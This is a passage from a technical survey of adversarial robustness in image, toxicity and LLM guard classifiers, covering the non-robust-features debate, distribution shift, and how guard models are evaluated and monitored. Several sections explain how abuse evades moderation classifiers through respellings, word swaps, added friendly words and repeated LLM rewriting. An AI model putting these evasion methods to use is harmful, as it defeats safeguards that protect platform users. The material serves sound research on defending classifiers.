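People may have adversarial examples to a small degree. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) showed people images very briefly and found that perturbations made to fool networks biased their answers towards the label the attacker wanted. This bias under time pressure is weaker than a confident mistake that an attacker could cause on any image. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) considers it "exceedingly unlikely" that people have adversarial examples in the strict sense, where a tiny change to any image could make someone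 see any chosen object, but concedes that nobody knows for certain. Researchers can use a network's weights to calculate the worst change to an image, but they can't do this for a brain, so they might miss such examples even if they exist.

A recent explanation is that people and networks divide the same space of images differently. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the set of natural images people recognise as that class.

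In a simple model with 3,072 dimensions, a 20-dimensional flat region through the origin is on average 0.997 away from a random point at distance 1 from the origin, so it is hardly closer than the origin. If the region has 3,000 dimensions, the distance is about 0.15. A network whose "cat" region extends in nearly every direction will therefore have an input it labels "cat" close to any picture. The objection about people refutes the claim that input dimension alone causes adversarial examples, but not the claim that dimension makes them likely once a network has learned such regions.

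### From pixels to words

In all these arguments, the attacker can change each input by an arbitrarily small amount, but a writer can't change a word that way. A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the score varies smoothly with those numbers. But someone writing a post can only replace one embedding with another.

Small shifts still add up under this restriction, but less than before. Suppose a hateful post has 20 words, each with 10 variants that a reader would accept, and each exchange shifts $z$ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Exchanging all 20 words at random would typically shift $z$ by about 0.45, while choosing the best variant of every word would lower it by about 3. That is about seven times the random shift, a much smaller advantage than for an image, because only 20 contributions add up. Even so,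 the best single exchange out of 200 would lower $z$ by about 0.27, enough to take our post from 0.83 to below 0.80.

Counting leads to a similar result without assuming that the shifts add up. The post has $20 \times 10 = 200$ versions with one changed word. There are 190 pairs of words and 100 combinations for each pair, so it has 19,000 versions with two changed words. As with repeated attempts on Perspective, if the classifier wrongly passes a share $p$ of $N$ versions, the chance that at least one gets through is

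$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If a classifier misjudges one in 10,000 altered versions of a post, the chance that at least one version evades it is 2 percent for one-word changes and 85 percent for two-word changes. A classifier can therefore be right about 99.99 percent of altered versions and still be evaded by changing at most two words in most posts.

This assumes that errors occur fairly independently across versions and posts. If instead one post in 1,000 has errors in a tenth of its versions and the others have none, the overall error rate is the same, but a writer can't evade the classifier with any version of the other 999 posts. AutoMod's reliable recognition of some frequent slurs suggests that real errors do cluster. The count of 19,000 is also too high if two changes that are acceptable separately make the post unreadable together. Finding a rare error also takes many attempts, which are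 easy to make with a downloaded guard model but not on a platform that bans accounts.

The off-manifold accounts can also apply to text. If they are correct, respellings should fool a classifier more readily than common synonyms do, because respellings rarely appear in ordinary writing. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) builds a defense on this idea. The defense trains a second network to learn which embeddings ordinary sentences produce, then moves each new input's embedding onto that set before classifying it. This can help only if the new embedding preserves the meaning of the original input.

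### Whether larger models are harder to fool

The error-volume argument suggests that if a larger model makes fewer errors, the remaining ones should be farther away. The strongest evidence on text comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). Howe, McKenzie and colleagues turned language models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters into classifiers, then attacked each one by adding short strings to texts it had classified correctly. The table gives some results for Pythia, a family of models that differ mainly in size.

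| Task | Clean accuracy, smallest model | Clean accuracy, largest model | Attack success as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.861 | 0.955 | Falls from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Email, spam or not | 0.980 | 0.990 | Higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million |
| Which of two words is longer | 0.876 | 0.960 | No clear change |

The film-review results fit the error-volume argument, and the spam results partly fit, because accuracy there had little room to improve. The word-length results do not fit, since accuracy rose by more than 8 points while robustness stayed the same. However, accuracy on ordinary texts may be the wrong measure, because the argument concerns errors on randomly altered texts, and a larger model could improve on one kind of text without improving on the other. In Qwen2.5, a newer model family, size helped on film reviews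 and on judging which replies were harmless, but not on spam.

Attack success rose smoothly as Howe and colleagues used more computing power, even when the attack only tried random strings. The counting argument predicts this kind of rise. If every text had the same error rate, success would climb from 10 to 90 percent as the number of random attempts grew 22-fold. A slower climb would mean that some texts are much harder to disguise than others, so researchers could also use these curves to test whether errors cluster.

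Other work on text gives no reason to expect larger models to be more robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared versions of a reward model, which scores the quality of replies. The versions had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion version was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences worked better as the models got larger. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that smaller guard models were more accurate in two families. Llama Guard 3 classified 59.9 percent of prompts correctly with 1 billion parameters and 48.4 percent with 8 billion, and ShieldGemma classified 62.4 percent correctly with 2 billion and 54.7 percent with 9 billion. These accuracies cover a whole set of prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of small changes, and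 the versions may differ in training as well as size.

More favourable results come from settings less similar to content moderation. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), each tenfold increase in the size of a vision model lowered the attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. That figure includes results for random perturbations and two standard sets of corrupted or restyled images, so it partly measures robustness to changes that were not designed to fool the model. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) proves that greater capacity improves robustness in simplified linear models, but describes its test on BERT features as a stress test, not a validation.

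Increasing a model's size improves robustness more reliably after adversarial training. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, five rounds of this training cut attack success from above 90 percent to below 20 percent on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that search for relevant documents: their robustness followed a regular trend with size only after adversarial training.

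At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, doubling computing power helped an attacker more than it helped a defender, although the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Models trained against strings added to the end of a text also resisted strings placed slightly earlier, and larger models resisted them better. The training did not reliably protect models of any size against strings added to the beginning.

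## How fragile patterns in the training data create weaknesses

Geometry can explain how a small change reaches a decision boundary, but not why training makes a network so sensitive in some directions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that those directions help the network get the right answer. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people don't notice and that a small change can reverse. An attack reverses patterns that work on ordinary inputs, so the classifier predicts the wrong label.

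### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, whether or not a network represents it as a direction. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

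The feature is robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst change $\delta$ in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calculates how much an attack can weaken a linear feature. If the inputs vary along the feature's direction with a standard deviation of $s$, a change of length $\epsilon$ can lower the feature's correlation with the label by $\epsilon / s$. For example, if two features both have a correlation of 0.3 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the attack can reduce the correlation to 0.2 for a feature with $s = 1$, but to −0.7 for one with $s = 0.1$, which then points to the wrong class. A feature is therefore fragile when ordinary inputs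 differ only slightly along it, as in Tanay and Griffin's picture of a tilted boundary.

Goh looked for features that were both useful and fragile in photographs of trucks and frogs. Among the main directions in which the images varied, the fragile ones each predicted little, but adding many of them together produced such a feature.

The definition also includes features that Ilyas and colleagues did not intend. If a useful, robust feature is mixed with a useless, fragile one, the mixture can count as useful and non-robust, even though all its information comes from the robust part. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all the real data. Support for the account therefore comes mainly from experiments.

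### Training on images with the wrong labels

In their central experiment, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They assigned each training image a target class and searched for a small change that made the network choose that class. They limited the change to a Euclidean length of 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. If the change were spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, each would shift by at most about 2 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. They then labelled the altered image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a cat might carry the label "deer". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

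In one version, the researchers chose the target class at random. The new network classified 63.3 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. In the other version, they used a fixed rule that gave every image the label of the next class in the list, so all cats were labeled as deer, and the new network still classified 43.7 percent correctly. On a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9 percent with random targets and 64.4 percent with the fixed rule.

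Under the fixed rule, the visible content of the images is evidence for the wrong answer, so a network that learned only from that content would call every real cat a deer and score close to zero. The new network must have learned to recognise real deer from the small changes. At least some of the changes that fool an ordinary network therefore contain patterns that also occur in unaltered images of the target class and help to identify them. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way.

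The version with random targets is weaker evidence, because the attack also shifts robust features slightly. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1 towards the assigned label. If the labels are random, the feature starts with no correlation to them and ends with a correlation of about 0.1, which a network can learn from. If all cats are labelled as dogs and all dogs as cats, the correlation changes from −1 to about −0.9, so a network that relied on this feature would mislabel ordinary images.

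Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier on robust features alone. The classifier scored 23.5 percent on ordinary test images when trained on the random-target data, but only 6.8 percent when trained on the fixed-rule data. Goh compares the 23.5 percent with a total of 88 percent, which appears to be the ImageNet figure. The correct CIFAR-10 total is 63.3 percent, so robust features could account for a larger share of the result than in Goh's comparison. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the fixed-rule version.

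### Objections from the 2019 discussion

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine these results. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Goh and Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, each repeated the relabelling experiment successfully. Researchers still disagreed about what the experiment meant.

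In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) found that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels classified 49.7 percent of the test images correctly. Wallace argues that the wrong labels pass on what the first network has learned, and that the relabelling experiment is another case of this.

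In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that one network passes its features to the other, but reply that this works only because those features are useful on real images. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog, and the second network could then learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs. The fixed rule also answers part of Wallace's objection. Wallace's labels came from the first network's predictions, but the fixed rule assigns labels without using the network, so what the network learned can enter the data only through the changes to the images.

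Nakkiran's objection limits the account more. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network while ten similar networks still recognised the original class. These attacks succeeded about 99 percent of the time on the network they were made for, but a new network trained on the altered images learned almost nothing about the target classes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) later found the same in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives accuracy in percent on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images after training on relabelled images. The attack budgets differ between studies.

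| Study | Random targets | Fixed rule | Fixed rule, attacks specific to one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3 | 43.7 | – |
| Nakkiran, Euclidean norm | – | 33.2 | 2.8 |
| Nakkiran, maximum norm | – | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| Crawford and colleagues | 62.0 | 33.4 | 7.8 |

Small changes that contain no useful patterns can also fool a network. Nakkiran calls these attacks bugs, meaning quirks of one trained network rather than properties of the data. Engstrom and colleagues reply that their claim doesn't rule out bugs, but that fixing them would still leave the network vulnerable through its non-robust features.

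They also say that networks trained under the fixed rule learn the fragile patterns better than the visible ones. Nakkiran's results support this for the Euclidean norm but not for the maximum norm. With the Euclidean norm, the new network gave the correct label to 33.2 percent of test images and the shifted label, which it had learned from the visible content, to 27.3 percent. With the maximum norm, it gave the correct label to 23.7 percent and the shifted one to 40.4 percent. The fragile patterns are useful in both cases, but networks don't always learn them better than the visible ones.

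Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns. The images were all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on these images. But when a network was trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 could fool it on almost every test image. A network stopped after one pass through the data was robust. Moderation data also contain disputed labels, so a classifier trained to fit them all might develop similar weaknesses, though Nakkiran did not test text.

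To estimate how common the two kinds of attack are, Crawford and colleagues checked whether an attack on one network also changed the outputs of four others trained the same way. They counted it as a bug if those outputs hardly changed. With changes of at most 3 on the 0 to 255 scale, about 40 percent of successful attacks were bugs by their loosest cutoff, but with changes of up to 8, only 0.2 percent were. But all five networks learned from the same images, so a quirk of that training set could affect all of them and look like a useful pattern.

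### Whether the patterns are real features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. They rebuilt each training image so that an adversarially trained network represented it almost the same way as the original, but the patterns this network ignored no longer predicted the label. A new network trained normally on the rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 21.9 percent against changes of length 0.5, compared with 0 percent for a network trained normally on the original images and 70.9 percent for an adversarially trained one. Changing only the data produced some robustness, but much less than adversarial training.

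The gap was wider when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment. With changes of up to 8 per colour value, the network trained on rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 2.0 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for adversarial training. Most attacks that succeeded against the rebuilt-image network also affected the comparison networks, so they conclude that fragile patterns had returned. They argue that robust features are partly made of fragile ones, so a network trained normally can learn the fragile parts again.

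Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, conclude instead from the weakness of such networks that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. They also question whether non-robust features are useful in general. They made two sets of images, one with mainly robust features and one with mainly non-robust ones, and trained networks on each in four ways. One way used labels, and the other three were self-supervised, meaning that the network learned from the images alone, for example by filling in missing patches. They measured usefulness by dividing the accuracy reached with each set by the accuracy reached with ordinary images.

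On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. This result weakens the claim that non-robust features are as informative as shape or colour. But moderation classifiers learn from labelled posts, so a shortcut that works only in training with labels is enough to make them vulnerable. The objection may matter more for classifiers built on language models, which learn mostly from unlabelled text before being trained to moderate.

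Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, hypothesise that many of these patterns, though they look strange, are small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, an attacker could add traces of whiskers to an image without drawing a cat.

Gorton and Lewis instead attribute the relabelling result to superposition, arguing that the altered images contain interfering combinations of useful features. A change that makes a cat look like a deer to the first network might slightly activate dozens of unrelated features whose directions overlap with "deer". A real deer need not have any of those features, so learning to associate them with deer should help a new network only if its own features overlap in much the same way. Their three main experiments don't test this. Researchers could do so by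 repeating the relabelling experiment with a second network that has enough dimensions to keep its features separate. That network should learn much less about real images if Gorton and Lewis are right, but should still learn if Ilyas and colleagues are right.

### Why robust learning needs more data

A network may also rely on fragile patterns because it has seen too few examples to learn better ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, a 2018 paper by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, describes a theoretical model in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of values in each input.

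A simplified case with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Let $d$ be 10,000. Every input averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 5. To set its weights, the classifier reverses the signs of the training examples from the second class, then averages all $n$ examples. Each weight is then 1 plus an error of typical size $5/\sqrt{n}$.

When the model is trained on a single example, the errors in its weights are five times as large as the correct weights. These errors mostly cancel on new data. The score averages about 10,000 in the right direction and varies by about 2,550, so mistakes are very rare. An attacker who can move each input by 0.5 can make all the errors push the score the same way, which shifts it by about 20,000 and reverses nearly every answer. With 25 examples, the errors shrink to the size of the correct weights, and the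 same attack shifts the score by only about 5,800, so nearly every answer stays the same.

The square root comes from the noise level. A single example is enough to train an accurate classifier if the noise grows no faster than $d^{1/4}$. To withstand an attack of fixed size, the errors in the weights must stay small, so the number of examples $n$ has to grow with the square of the noise, which is $\sqrt{d}$ when the noise grows as $d^{1/4}$.

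Ilyas and colleagues think this fits their account, since a network that must ignore fragile patterns gets less information from each example. But a shortage of data alone cannot explain the relabelling result, because a new network would not learn about real images from errors caused only by too few examples.

Toxic examples can be scarce even in a large dataset. Kurita and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 159,000 Wikipedia comments, of which only about 15,000 (9.5 percent) were toxic. Any particular respelling of an insult probably appears in very few of them, and smaller languages have even less data.

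### Single words in toxicity data

The relabelling experiments used images, but the definition of a non-robust feature also applies to text if the allowed changes are edits that preserve the meaning for a reader. The exact spelling of a slur is an example, because it is good evidence of abuse in ordinary comments, but changing a letter can remove that evidence. Unlike the patterns in images, the spelling is visible to people, who can usually still read the altered word.

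We can see how this reliance develops in the simplest toxicity classifiers. A logistic regression on word counts gives each word one weight, adds the weights up to get $z$, and converts $z$ to a score between 0 and 1. Kurita and colleagues used such a model to measure how strongly each word was associated with toxicity. Suppose a slur adds 3.5 to $z$ and the rest of the comment contributes −2, so that $z = 1.5$ and the score is 0.82. If the writer respells the slur in a way that never occurred in the training data, the word adds nothing, and the score falls to 0.12. If nearly all the slurs in the training data used the standard spelling, learning subtler patterns would have done little to reduce the classifier's training error.

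Networks that split words into fragments can recognise some respellings, but Kurita and colleagues point out that swapping two letters changes the fragments of different words in completely different ways, so training on one disguised insult may not help with another. They built a defense that predicts the intended word from its letters and its context. It uses context because "duck" can be a bird or a disguised swear word. The defense handled respellings better than several strong alternatives, but adding harmless words to a comment could still defeat it. Anyone can add such words, and restoring the spelling doesn't help because they really are more common in harmless comments.

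Names of social groups cause a different problem, because a classifier can also learn to treat them as evidence of toxicity. Suppose a training set has 10,000 comments, of which 900 are toxic. The name of one minority appears in 100 comments, and 60 of those are toxic because people often attack that minority. Comments with the name are therefore toxic 60 percent of the time, compared with about 8.5 percent for comments without it. If a classifier's only input is whether the name is present, the name will add about 2.8 to $z$. "My neighbours are" followed by the group's name would score 0.60, although the sentence is harmless.

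The name is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't a reason for it. It misleads the classifier even on unaltered text, while the slur's spelling stops being a reliable cue only when somebody changes it.

| Pattern | Why it predicts the label | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact spelling of a slur | The word usually expresses abuse | Respelled abuse gets through |
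| Name of a minority | Abusive comments often mention the group | Harmless comments are flagged |
| Friendly words | Harmless comments use them more often | Abuse with friendly words added gets through |

The two problems also need different remedies. If the platform adds 500 harmless comments that mention the minority, only 10 percent of comments with the name are toxic, and the name's effect on $z$ falls from 2.8 to about 0.2. Adding harmless comments doesn't reduce the classifier's reliance on the slur's standard spelling, which is still excellent evidence of toxicity. For the slur, the platform needs to train the classifier on other spellings with the same label, or use software to restore the standard spelling before the text reaches the classifier.

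AutoMod made both kinds of error, but the tests could not show whether its reliance on single words came from training data or from a list of words Twitch had given it.

### Vulnerability without a change in the data

In their contribution to the Distill discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer treat non-robust features as a special case of a familiar problem, in which models rely on superficial correlations and fail when the data change. The two explanations overlap because an attacked input differs from the training data. But the formal definition of a non-robust feature does not require the population of inputs to change. Both of its conditions average over the same data, and the second adds only an attacker who may alter each input slightly.

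In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the test images came from the same collection as the training images. The ordinary network classified 95 percent of the test images correctly, but none of them after changes of length 0.5. More images from the same collection would have contained the same fragile patterns, and normal training would still have rewarded the network for using them.

A platform could separate the effects of distribution shift and fragile patterns by drawing its training and test posts at random from the same week. Errors from distribution shift should then largely disappear on the unaltered test posts, but small edits to those posts should still defeat a classifier that relies on fragile patterns.

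## How live traffic differs from the training data

A classifier can also fail because the posts it receives no longer resemble the ones it was trained on. Training posts are always older than live ones, and in the meantime users take up new topics, new words and new ways of being abusive. This change, called distribution shift, can happen without an attacker. But attackers cause some of it, so adversarial examples might just be a severe case of shift.

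### Kinds of shift

Let $x$ be a post and $y$ its correct label. Training data and live traffic each have a distribution $P(x, y)$, which describes how often each combination of post and label occurs.

Researchers call it covariate shift when new forms of input change the distribution of posts, $P(x)$, but not the correct label for a given post, $P(y \mid x)$. For example, if users start to write "unalive" instead of "kill", a threat containing the new word should still be labeled a threat, but the classifier may never have seen that word.

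Label shift is a change in $P(y)$, the share of posts that break the rules, while violations and harmless posts each look the same as before. For example, a football final might raise that share by bringing more insults of the usual kind. The classifier's recall stays the same, but its precision changes. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.80 removed 130 of 200 violations and 40 of 9,800 harmless posts, for a precision of 0.76. If violations rose from 2 to 10 percent of posts, precision would rise to 0.95. If they fell to 0.5 percent, precision would drop to 0.44, so most removals would be mistakes.

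Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the probability that a post $x$ has the label $y$. It occurs when a rule or a word's meaning changes. If a platform bans comparisons between people and animals, posts that make them become violations even though they were acceptable before. Posts can also become violations without a new rule when a harmless word becomes an insult.

All of these changes can happen without users knowing that a classifier exists. But once users notice what it removes, they may change what they write, and the distribution then depends on the classifier $f$, which we can write as $P_f(x, y)$. For example, a new spelling that spreads because it evades the classifier would lose its appeal once a replacement classifier caught it, while one that spreads because it is fashionable would stay in use.

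### Falling recall in an unchanged classifier

A classifier might catch 90 percent of violations in familiar forms and 40 percent of those in new forms. Its overall recall is a weighted average of the two rates, as with plain and disguised posts. The table shows what happens to 1,000 violations when the share in new forms rises from 2 to 20 percent.

| | 2 percent in new forms | 20 percent in new forms |
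|---|---|---|
| Familiar forms, caught | 882 of 980 | 720 of 800 |
| New forms, caught | 8 of 20 | 80 of 200 |
| Overall recall | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| New forms as a share of all misses | 11 percent | 60 percent |

Recall falls by 9 points although the model has not changed. A platform that counts only its removals would see them drop from 890 to 800 and might conclude that abuse had become rarer. The posts it caught would also be a poor training set for the next version, because new forms make up 20 percent of the violations but only 10 percent of those caught.

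The same arithmetic can hide low recall in a language with few of the violations. If recall is 90 percent in English, which has 98 percent of the violations, and 40 percent in a language with the other 2 percent, overall recall is still 89 percent.

### Guard models on unseen prompts

Public benchmarks can overstate how well a classifier will perform on new traffic. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content and hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. Each classifier was a simple model that took a language model's activations as input. The data came from 18 public datasets totalling 105,000 prompts.

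Researchers usually test such a classifier on prompts set aside at random from the same datasets it was trained on. Tested this way, one classifier had an AUC of 0.996, meaning that a random malicious prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 99.6 percent of the time. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the one left out. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the malicious prompt failed to score higher 8.8 percent of the time, up from 0.4 percent. With activations from four language models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

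Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of classifiers trained on different data, since a score of 0.7 can mean different things for different classifiers. However, accuracy also fell on individual datasets, by 1.2 to 25.4 points on the six with official test sets.

The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so anything that identifies the source also gives away the label. Business emails, for instance, all came from a harmless collection. To find such shortcuts, Fomin compared each feature's weight $w_j$ in the full classifier with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ after removing dataset $i$:

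$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.15, so most of its weight came from that dataset. By this measure, 28 to 44 percent of the most influential features were shortcuts. These resemble the fragile patterns in the previous section, except that they fail without anyone changing the prompt. Standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap.

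Finished guard models also do worse on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten of them on 1,300 public prompts and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0 percent on the public prompts to 33.8 percent on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 points.

Accuracy on the two sets is hard to compare directly because, by the paper's totals, the public set has 500 harmless prompts and the new set has 10. A guard model that passes nearly everything classifies most harmless prompts correctly, so it scores higher on the public set. If it passed 98 percent of harmless prompts and caught 20 percent of harmful ones in both sets, its accuracy would be 50 percent on the public set and 25 percent on the new one.

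This cannot explain Qwen3Guard's result. It made about 117 errors on the public prompts, so it caught at least 85 percent of the 800 harmful ones even if every error was a miss. On the new set, it classified about 49 prompts correctly, so it caught at most 36 percent of the 135 harmful ones. The paper suggests that the model had seen the public prompts, or similar ones, in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented the request as business or academic research. Researchers could separate these two possible causes by testing the model on new prompts written in the style of the public ones.

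A model with a small gap can still perform poorly. For example, a model that labels half of each set correctly has no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was one of two models that sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of labelling it.

Some apparent failures to generalise come from a change in what counts as a violation. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one public detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, and an F1 of 0.000 on 200 prompts it had not seen. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation, but the detector was built to find prompt injection (text that tries to override an AI system's instructions), while the unseen set consists of harmful and harmless requests. A plain request for something dangerous doesn't try to override instructions, so the detector could score zero on this set even if it works as designed.

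The same caution applies to *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), which tested three open guard models on 13 datasets. The models' average accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.69, and they missed 46 to 59 percent of the inputs labelled harmful. At least five of the datasets concern prompt injection or attempts to extract hidden information, which a guard model trained on harmful content might not treat as unsafe.

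### Other languages, machine-written text and coded language

The review *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) cites a study in which misinformation detectors trained on widely used languages lost substantial accuracy on regional Indian ones. Posts in a language that is rare in the training data are a new form of input, and their words can also carry different meanings. An insult that is mild in one country may be grave in another, so a platform that translates its training posts and keeps the old labels may train the classifier on wrong labels.

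Machine-written text is another new form. A language model can write fluent abuse with standard spelling and no slurs, and produce as many versions as a user wants. Research on fake news offers indirect evidence of the effect. *RADAR* (2026) reports that detectors built on small language models remain brittle when someone changes a few words or facts in an article, and that attackers can use a language model to keep rewriting an article until it passes the detector.

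*LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (2024) examined a related task, detecting short, news-like posts written by machines. A detector trained for this task generalised to unfamiliar language models and attacks but failed on new human-written text, apparently because it had overfitted to the human writing in its training data. A platform that used such a detector to find automated abuse might therefore flag ordinary users after a change of topic.

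Coded language is harder to handle than respelling. Software can turn a misspelled slur back into the original, but a code word is already spelled correctly. For example, a community might start using the name of a fruit for a minority. If 500 hateful comments and 10,000 harmless ones contain the word each month, a classifier that flagged every mention would be wrong about 95 percent of the time. Within the community's own threads, however, 90 percent of mentions might be hateful. The classifier therefore needs information about where a comment appeared, but many classifiers receive only its text.

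Retraining may not help, because reviewers who don't know the coded meaning will label the hateful comments harmless. The classifier then learns to accept the new use of the word. To correct this, the platform needs reviewers who know the community, or reports from the people the comments target. "Unalive" is an easier case, since it has no older, harmless meaning and most readers can guess the new one.

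### Detecting a shift without labels

Labelling a sample of live traffic takes time, and sometimes people aren't allowed to read it. Faulkner and colleagues describe AI services that promise customers not to retain their inputs or let staff read them, so the operator can see a guard model's decisions but can't check whether they were correct.

One attempt to fill the gap used a second model to predict whether each decision was correct. When the second model was GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, its predictions were right 84 percent of the time for the weakest of the three guard models, which was itself 58 percent accurate. But predicting whether a yes-or-no decision is correct amounts to making the decision again. An operator who reversed every decision the second model predicted to be wrong would have a classifier with 84 percent accuracy. The second model is therefore another guard model,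 and it may fail on new traffic for its own reasons. For Qwen3Guard, the version of the second model with the best average improved on the guard model in only 6 of the 13 datasets.

Another approach is to monitor the classifier's scores for changes. Leong (2026) tested this on four models in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Two were small classifiers with 86 million parameters, a fine-tuned DeBERTa and KoalaAI's Text-Moderation. The other two were guard models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). In a later version of the June 2026 study, Leong corrected errors in the detector's code and reran the tests.

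Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of a different kind. The monitor compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample from the start of the stream. For every possible score $s$, it calculated the share of prompts at or below $s$ in both samples, then took the largest difference:

$$D = \sup_s \left|\hat F_{\text{recent}}(s) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(s)\right|.$$

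The detector raised an alarm when $D$ exceeded a threshold set on harmless streams. Four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random repetitions gave 800 tests. The table gives the average delay, in prompts, between the start of the shift and the alarm.

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long texts | Public jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
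| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 cells. Leong counts 694 of them, or 86.8 percent, as valid detections. He excludes the other 106 because the monitor also raised a false alarm in them, either before the shift or on a matching stream without a shift.

The choice of classifier accounted for 24.8 percent of the variance in delay, and the kind of shift for 23.9 percent. Their interaction accounted for another 18.6 percent, meaning that some classifiers were unusually slow or fast on particular shifts. For example, DeBERTa was slowest on the optimised suffixes, while Llama Guard was fastest on them. But Leong says the size of the interaction is not robust. The calculation leaves out the 106 invalid cells, and when Leong filled them in with estimates,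 the interaction's share fell to between 2 and 3 percent. These shares describe how quickly an alarm came and don't measure how much accuracy the classifier lost.

The kinds of shift are also less distinct than they sound. All the earlier prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so every stream combined a new form of input with a sudden rise in violations. The software cut each text off after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless filler in two thirds of the long texts. Some of the paraphrases and Singlish prompts were refusals from the language model asked to write them.

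A short calculation shows when this kind of monitor can work. If a share $m$ of the recent prompts comes from the new source and the rest are unchanged, then, apart from sampling noise,

$$D = m \cdot \sup_s \left|F_{\text{new}}(s) - F_{\text{ref}}(s)\right| \le m.$$

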